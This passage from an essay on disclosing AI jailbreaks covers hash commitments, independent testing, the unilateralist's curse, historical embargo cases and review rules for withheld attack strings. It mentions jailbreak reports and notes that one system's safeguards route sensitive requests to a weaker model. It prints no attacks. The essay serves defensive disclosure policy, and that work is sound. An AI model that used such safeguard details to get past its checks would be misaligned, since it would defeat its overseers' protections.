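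Claims about open-weight models are easier to verify because the researcher has the weights and can hold the random choices constant so that answers repeat. But someone still has to judge the answers.

### When nobody can check

Suppose two researchers each find a jailbreak that works on 40% of requests. One reports 40% and the other reports 95%, and both withhold their prompts. The second gets press coverage and perhaps a job. If this happens often, honest researchers will learn to exaggerate, and the public will start ignoring all of them.

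A large company can face the same suspicion when it has good reasons for secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software bugs, 99% of them still unpatched. Publishing the details would have endangered the software's users, but outsiders couldn't check the number without those details.

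*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attacked the claim because the cybersecurity section of Anthropic's technical report gave no count of previously unknown flaws, no list of their public identification numbers, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. The post is polemical, and missing evidence doesn't make a claim false. But Anthropic could have published severity totals and a false-positive rate without helping an attacker.

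Anthropic's public ledger now partly addresses the complaint. It counts the identification numbers and public advisories issued for the company's findings, and once a flaw is disclosed, anyone can compare it with its hash. Until then, readers still have to trust that each hash stands for a real flaw.

Symbolic Software makes a related point about Google's proof, asking whether everyone who might copy this kind of disclosure deserves the same trust as Google. A practice that works for a careful team may also protect a careless or dishonest one. For jailbreaks, the best safeguard is to have someone else run the attack.

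### Ask someone else to run it

The affected developer is the obvious choice to verify the claim because it has the model and can see the prompts with little added risk. Its confirmation is also convincing, since a company rarely admits to a safeguard failure that didn't happen. UK AISI could report that both developers had reproduced its automated attack, which made its redacted paper much more credible.

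A developer's denial or silence is worth much less. DeepSeek was the only company with a statement in CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks. The note's main text lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but the vendor table lists it as "Not Affected". DeepSeek's statement thanked the reporter and called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. The company seems to have disputed the label more than the result. A reader who looked only at the table would think the attack had failed.

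An AI safety institute or another independent tester could better settle such a disagreement. The tester should choose its own requests and keep them from the researcher until the test is over, so the researcher can't tune the attack to them. It should also run the same requests without the jailbreak, to show what the attack adds, and have a subject expert read a sample of the answers.

Testing an attack on more requests gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. If it succeeds on 18 of 20 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it succeeds on 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. Either result would show that the jailbreak is serious, but 20 requests are too few to compare it with another jailbreak.

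The tester could then publish a short signed statement containing:

- the hash of the attack file that it tested
- the model, its settings and the dates of the test
- the number of requests, who chose them, and how many succeeded with and without the jailbreak
- who judged the answers and how many an expert read
- whether the developer had already applied a fix
- who paid for the test, and any ties to the researcher or developer

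For example, an institute might write, "On 14 May we tested the file with this hash on 100 weapons-related requests that its author had not seen. It succeeded on 90, compared with 2 when we asked directly." That would give the public both the date and the evidence, and most people would find it easier to understand than a zero-knowledge proof.

The hash in the statement stops anyone from quietly swapping in a better attack later. If the researcher improves the jailbreak, the new version needs a new hash and a new test.

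### Get recognition that lasts

None of this helps a researcher's career much unless their name is attached. CERT/CC's note does this well by crediting David Kuzsmar for the first jailbreak and Jacob Liddle for the second, under a permanent number that either can put on a CV. A researcher who needs the attack string kept private would want the same credit with less description of the method, and should agree on the wording with CERT/CC before it publishes.

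0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, publishes summaries instead of the full prompts. Each entry in its *Public Disclosures* describes the attack in a few sentences and gives its severity and highest score. That is enough to show that a finding exists, but some summaries also reveal the kind of story or disguise the attacker used, which would be too much detail to publish for an attack like Icaro Lab's.

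0DIN also sells early access. One version of the page listed 61 public entries and 601 hidden ones, and 0DIN offered paying customers the details hundreds of days before publication. Security companies may put those details to good use, but before submitting anything, a researcher with a weapons jailbreak should find out who the customers are, what they receive, and whether the public entry will carry the researcher's name.

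A bounty payment shows that the developer took the finding seriously, but it does nothing for the researcher's reputation if they can't mention it. A researcher who accepts a strict NDA should at least ask for a letter that they can show to employers, saying that they found a serious flaw.

For academics, the most valuable credit is usually a peer-reviewed paper, but reviewers may need to see the withheld material. Schwarz (2025), an independent researcher, provides for this in *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of weaknesses in language models. He publishes redacted prompts, scoring rules and summary results, and shares the full transcripts confidentially with reviewers, editors and affected providers.

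Schwarz also offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files, so they can later confirm that everyone received the same data. This would be useful if a reviewer and a developer disagreed about whether the attack worked. He could go further and print the hash in the paper, which would let any reader confirm that the files existed by the publication date without revealing their contents.

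Sharing exploit details with reviewers in confidence creates more copies that might leak, and few reviewers are qualified to judge a pathogen protocol. Instead, the custodian could run the attack for the reviewers, or the reviewers could read an institute's signed test result and ask the institute questions about it.

Security and machine-learning conferences set their own rules about withheld artifacts (the prompts, code and data behind a paper) and can change them each year. A researcher should read the current rules and write to the programme chairs before submitting. The important questions are:

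- Will the conference consider a paper whose main artifact stays private permanently?
- Can reviewers inspect the artifact confidentially, and who will keep it afterwards?
- Will the conference accept a test by an outside institute in place of public code?
- Does withholding the artifact rule out prizes or the badges that some conferences give to reproducible work?

It is better to get these answers before writing the paper, because a paper may fail solely because its description is too vague, as the Paraphrase Project's first submission to Science did.

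### When someone else finds it

A researcher who publishes a paper but withholds the important part may lose credit to someone who rediscovers it, and others cannot improve on what was withheld. Trail of Bits observes that the most cited papers are usually those that explain their methods clearly and help others repeat the work.

In the quantum case, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (September 2026) compares its circuits with Google's and Schrottenloher's. It can use Schrottenloher's reported resource requirements, but it has only upper limits for Google's because Google still keeps the exact figures secret. Other researchers can try to beat Google's result, but only Schrottenloher's design is available for them to study and build on.

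Google hasn't lost all the credit for the ideas. Long and colleagues say their circuits build on a method that Khattar and colleagues introduced, and Tanuj Khattar co-wrote Google's paper. His credit comes from the part that he and his colleagues published openly.

If someone else publishes a similar jailbreak, the first researcher can open their hash commitment to a judge to prove they had theirs earlier. A fair rediscoverer would then add a sentence acknowledging them. The rediscoverer probably deserves credit too, for finding the attack independently. The first researcher shouldn't publish the attack string just to prove they were first.

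It is more useful to keep the attack secret and publish something other people can use, such as a better way to measure jailbreaks or a defence that works against the whole class of attacks. The researcher would have to check that the published work doesn't reveal the attack, but a good defence could earn more citations than the jailbreak would have.

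## Review the decision and end it when the reasons lapse

By the time a developer has fixed a serious jailbreak, the researcher is seldom the only person who has the attack string. Colleagues, the developer's staff, the custodian, a few vetted applicants and perhaps someone who found it independently may have it too. Any of them can permanently end the secrecy with one post. So permanent withholding needs a person or group with the authority to decide for all of them, and a date on which they must decide again.

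### The unilateralist's curse

Secrets can escape through theft or carelessness, but careful, public-spirited people can also publish something they shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how this can happen in a group. Each holder of the secret estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The holder who publishes is the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is probably too optimistic.

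The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other bidder thinks the winner has paid too much.

Suppose publication would in fact be harmful, and each of N holders independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

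With ten holders and p = 5%, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty holders it is 64%. Nobody in the example is malicious.

The value of p depends on how harmful publication would be. Bostrom and colleagues treat each holder's estimate of the value of publishing as the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each holder has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial, and with four holders the chance of a mistaken release is about 50%. If the true value is −3, each holder's chance of error is about 1 in 740, and even with ten holders the chance of a mistaken release is only about 1.3%. The curse is therefore worst for borderline material, such as a description of the technique, and weaker for material such as a working pathogen protocol, which almost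 everyone would agree not to publish.

Conversely, if every holder has a veto, one overcautious holder can block a publication that would do good. The table compares four rules for five holders who each have a 5% chance of misjudging in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of publishing when they should withhold | Chance of withholding when they should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may publish | 23% | Almost 0 |
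| One named holder decides | 5% | 5% |
| A majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five must agree to publish | Almost 0 | 23% |

Majority voting does well here only because the five make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to lift the curse. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning, but when a finding is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it, and they may not know who the other holders are. Each holder can also require a larger margin of benefit over harm before publishing. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, one of two holders should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds the harm by at least 0.54 standard deviations, and one of four should wait for a full standard deviation. Few people could do this calculation for a real jailbreak, but they can still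 apply the general rule that the more people who could have published and haven't, the more reluctant the next one should be.

The holders can also agree to let someone else decide. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that in a group of five, even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss. Bostrom and his coauthors don't recommend that rule. They prefer deferring to existing laws and customs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

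### Two broken embargoes

In October 2026, the PHP Foundation was preparing to announce two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that several people leaked the news and that the foundation moved its announcement forward by a day. Chainguard, a software security company, released a fix more than six hours before the embargo ended. Its chief executive defended the decision, saying he had first consulted several other researchers. This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since he evidently thought early release would help. Consulting the researchers didn't prevent it because none of them had the authority to stop the release.

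One of the other leaks happened because a self-employed consultant didn't know the flaws were under embargo, not because he misjudged the danger. He posted about them after a contact told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her. A custodian should therefore mark every copy of a withheld attack with the restriction and the name of whoever can lift it.

In November, a leak forced the security firm Calif to announce a flaw in Java ahead of schedule, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Fixes came out that afternoon and Calif published its analysis, but it withheld its exploits for specific applications. An attacker would have to adapt the exploit to each application, so withholding them still had some value. Similarly, a leak of part of a jailbreak finding is a poor reason to publish the rest.

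### The case for the lone dissenter

Deferring to a group has costs too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. One of their examples, Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859, was plainly a disaster. In another, the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Its staff argued that nuclear secrecy was letting a small elite set policy without public scrutiny, and Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were wrong.

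The objection is strong against a rule that would stop anyone from revealing a developer's negligence. It is a much weaker defence of posting an attack string, because a dissenter can expose the negligence with a summary. If publishing the summary turns out to be a mistake, the harm is some embarrassment for the company.

### Who should decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
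| Researcher | Knows the attack best and can act at once | Publishes for the credit, or stays silent out of fear |
| Developer | Can test its own fix and look for attempted misuse | Keeps its failures secret for too long |
| Independent panel | Can weigh evidence from both sides | Decides slowly, or can't enforce its decision |
| State | Can compel silence, and may have secret intelligence | Acts for political reasons or on a partial account |

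The researcher has to make the first decision, because someone must choose what to do on the day of the discovery, but the decision should not stay with the researcher for the next ten years. Developers' NDAs often let the developer veto publication, which keeps the attack string secret but does a poor job of preserving the public record.

Government decisions can be hard to predict. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Willison quoted a news report in which an anonymous source close to the administration's thinking said the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix" so that nobody felt dismissed. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but if it is even partly right, the outcome depended on manners as well as on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

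A small independent panel that decides by majority seems best for decisions about the attack string, the working details and the automation code. Its members should write down their own estimates before they discuss the case, so that they don't all adopt the first speaker's mistake. The developer and the researcher should give evidence but not vote. The US board that reviewed the bird flu papers described below has a similar split. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, it has 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting representatives of 15 federal agencies and departments.

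The panel would get its authority from contracts in which anyone who receives the withheld part first agrees to accept the panel's decision. The contracts can't bind someone who rediscovers that part independently, but a custodian that learns of such a person could at least tell them that the panel exists and that others have chosen to keep quiet.

### Bird flu: the redaction that lasted a few months

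In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of its known patients had died. (Some scientists thought that figure too high, because mild cases never reached a hospital.)

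The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors asked for the review, while *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says US officials did.

In December 2011, the board voted unanimously that the two papers should be published only without the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. The board had no legal power over the journals, so its advice could only lead to a request. Authorised researchers would still receive all the details under the plan, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

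The plan failed within months. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva produced a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries, who wanted both papers published in full. Days later the US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which gave more detail on how easily the viruses spread, and the board reversed its position. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

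The board had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first appeared. But board member Ken Berns gave another explanation: "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

The first of these is a sound reason to publish, but the second isn't, because failing to find a custodian has no bearing on how dangerous the details are. A jailbreak panel could face the same problem if it votes to withhold details before it has found a custodian.

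It is hard to show that the months of secrecy prevented any harm, but they gave outsiders time to examine the decision. About 40 flu researchers also paused this kind of work, at first for 60 days, and *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* puts the eventual length at a year. But the secrecy also delayed scientists who might have used the results to watch for dangerous mutations in birds.

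### Botulinum "type H": a danger that later tests removed

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that a bacterium from a sick infant made what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. The existing antitoxins didn't seem to work against it. Barash and Arnon published the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until doctors had a treatment.

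This withholding was better designed than the bird flu one because the scientists named the event that would end it. But other laboratories then studied the strain and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. Existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, so nobody needed to invent a treatment. The sequence became public in late 2014.

Keeping the gene sequence secret gained little, since the toxin was treatable all along. It also made the error in the first tests slower to find, because most specialists couldn't compare the gene with the ones they knew. The original decision still wasn't foolish, because if those tests had been right, publishing the sequence could have helped someone make a poison with no antidote.

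A panel of any size would probably have made the same choice in 2013, because all its members would have relied on the same antitoxin tests. So when secrecy rests on a claim about danger, someone independent should repeat the test behind that claim as soon as possible. For a jailbreak, this means asking a second expert whether the elicited output would really work before anyone commits to keeping the jailbreak secret for ten years.

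### Megamos: two years for one sentence

Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys. A car that uses it won't start unless the chip proves that it belongs to that car. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, researchers at British and Dutch universities, found weaknesses that could let a thief imitate a key. They told the chip's maker several months before they were due to present their paper at a conference in August 2013.

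Volkswagen, which used the chip, went to the High Court in London, arguing that the paper would reveal a secret algorithm and help criminals steal cars. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from software that anyone could buy online, and they refused to publish a version without it. In June 2013 the judge granted a temporary injunction. The paper appeared at the same conference in 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence.

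Unlike the bird flu board, the court could enforce its decision. But the injunction ended in a negotiation, and the cars on the road were still vulnerable because replacing their locks and keys would have been slow and expensive. The delay may have kept the method from some thieves, but it also left owners and insurers less well informed about a weakness that criminals could find in the same software the researchers had used.

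The final redaction was only one sentence. If removing it was enough to protect the cars in 2015, a neutral expert might have identified it in 2013, and the public would have had the rest of the paper two years sooner. Neither side had much reason to look for such a sentence while they argued over whether to publish everything or nothing about the algorithm.

### Pliny's "for now"

In July 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it "for now". This was out of character. His 28-member group, BT6, stands for "radical transparency" and "radical open-source", according to Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed him.

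No independent tester appears to have confirmed the claim, and Pliny doesn't appear to have since said what would end his silence. His record leaves it unclear whether to believe him. He is a skilled jailbreaker, and he independently found an attack much like Barton-Cooper's. But he also claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after it came out in June, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed this.

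Claims to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards need careful checking because the system hands requests on sensitive topics, such as biology or hacking, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An answer that looks forbidden might mean that someone bypassed the safeguards, or it might be one that Anthropic was content to let Opus 4.8 give. A tester would have to find out which model replied before judging the reply.

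Pliny apparently feared that releasing the jailbreak would lead to more government bans on models, which was understandable a few weeks after the Fable 5 suspension. But a change of policy in Washington could remove that reason overnight, while the jailbreak would remain just as useful to someone who wanted a weapon. A researcher who withholds an attack for several reasons should write them all down, because the others may still apply after one lapses.

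Saying "for now" is honest about uncertainty, and probably better than hastily promising permanent silence. It would be more useful with a review date and the name of someone else who could decide if Pliny lost interest.

### Events that should trigger a review

Some events are important enough that the panel should meet without waiting for the next scheduled review.

| Event | What it changes | What to do |
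|---|---|---|
| Someone else publishes the same attack | Secrecy protects less | Check that it really is the same; warn developers the same day; release only what is already public or helps defenders |
| Developers retire the affected models | Fewer systems are at risk | Test the successors and look for downloadable copies before releasing anything |
| A defence blocks the whole class of attacks | The details may lose their value to attackers | Have an independent tester search for variants, then consider releasing the working details |
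| Criminals use the attack | Some attackers already have it | Give defenders everything they need to detect it; warn the public without printing the string |
| The developer does nothing | Silence is protecting the developer | Publish the summary, but never the attack string; tell governments and other affected developers |
| A more capable model turns out to be vulnerable | The attack has become more dangerous | Tighten access, and cancel any planned release |

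Independent publication is the clearest trigger for ending the secrecy. Schrottenloher publicly matched Google's secret circuits, so everyone knew at once that keeping them secret no longer served a purpose. If a second researcher instead reports the same jailbreak confidentially, most attackers still don't have it, but the panel should raise its estimate of how quickly others will find it and use the new estimate in the formula for when to publish.

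Evidence of misuse can support either withholding details or publishing them. If one criminal group has a jailbreak, publishing the string would give it to all the others, but defenders who don't know what to look for can't stop even the first group. Developers, and companies that sell dangerous materials, may need a fuller description within hours, so the custodian should be able to send them one without waiting for a vote.

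Events outside AI can also be a reason to review the decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was right to reconsider when the world changed, but he decided alone, based on a guess about a secret foreign programme, and couldn't take back what he had disclosed.

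### Fixed renewal dates or silence by default

If silence is the default, a finding stays private until someone asks for its release. This policy takes little effort and guards against hasty publication. But the people with the most reason to ask may not know the finding exists, and those who do know may have moved on to other work, so it can stay secret simply because nobody is paying attention.

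A fixed renewal date means someone has to justify the secrecy again. One form is a sunset clause, under which the material becomes public unless the panel votes to renew. This works well for a summary but is reckless for an attack string, because a weapons jailbreak could be published by accident if the panel missed a meeting or the custodian went bankrupt.

Frequent votes on release create a version of the unilateralist's curse spread over time, because a panel can correct a mistaken renewal at its next meeting but can't undo a mistaken release. If each vote carried an independent 1% chance of a mistaken release, annual votes over 30 years would have a 26% chance of producing at least one, compared with about 10% for votes every three years.

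A better approach would be to keep the annual review but make release harder than renewal. The panel could require new evidence that a previously stated condition has been met, then a second vote some months later, preferably with some different members. If the votes were independent and each had a 1% chance of error, both would be wrong in only 1 in 10,000 cases. Real votes wouldn't be fully independent, but the second would still catch some mistakes.

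After each review, the panel should state publicly, in one line, that it met, what it decided and when it will meet again. If it misses a date, the custodian should announce that instead. Outsiders can then see whether the panel is still reviewing the decision, and the attack string stays private either way.

### What can come out later

The parts of a finding should have different defaults, because they lose their danger at different times or not at all.

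| Part | If the review date passes without a vote | What would justify release |
|---|---|---|
| Class of technique | Publish the agreed description | Developers have had time to test defences, or an expert would still need weeks to build the attack |
| Working details and attack string | Keep restricted | The attack and its close variants fail on every capable model, including downloadable ones, at two reviews in a row |
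| Automation code | Keep restricted | It no longer produces working attacks on any capable model |
| Elicited output | Keep withheld | Almost nothing |

Most techniques should eventually be published, because a general description of a five-year-old weakness is unlikely to be an attacker's best option. The exploit string itself may be published once it works only on models too weak to give dangerous help, though old downloadable models could delay that for a very long time.

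Retiring a model doesn't make the weapons instructions it wrote any safer to publish, because people can follow them without it. The type H sequence became safe to publish because existing antitoxin turned out to work. Elicited output could also become safe to publish if an expert finds that the procedure fails or a reliable countermeasure becomes widely available. Even then, the panel would have little reason to publish it.
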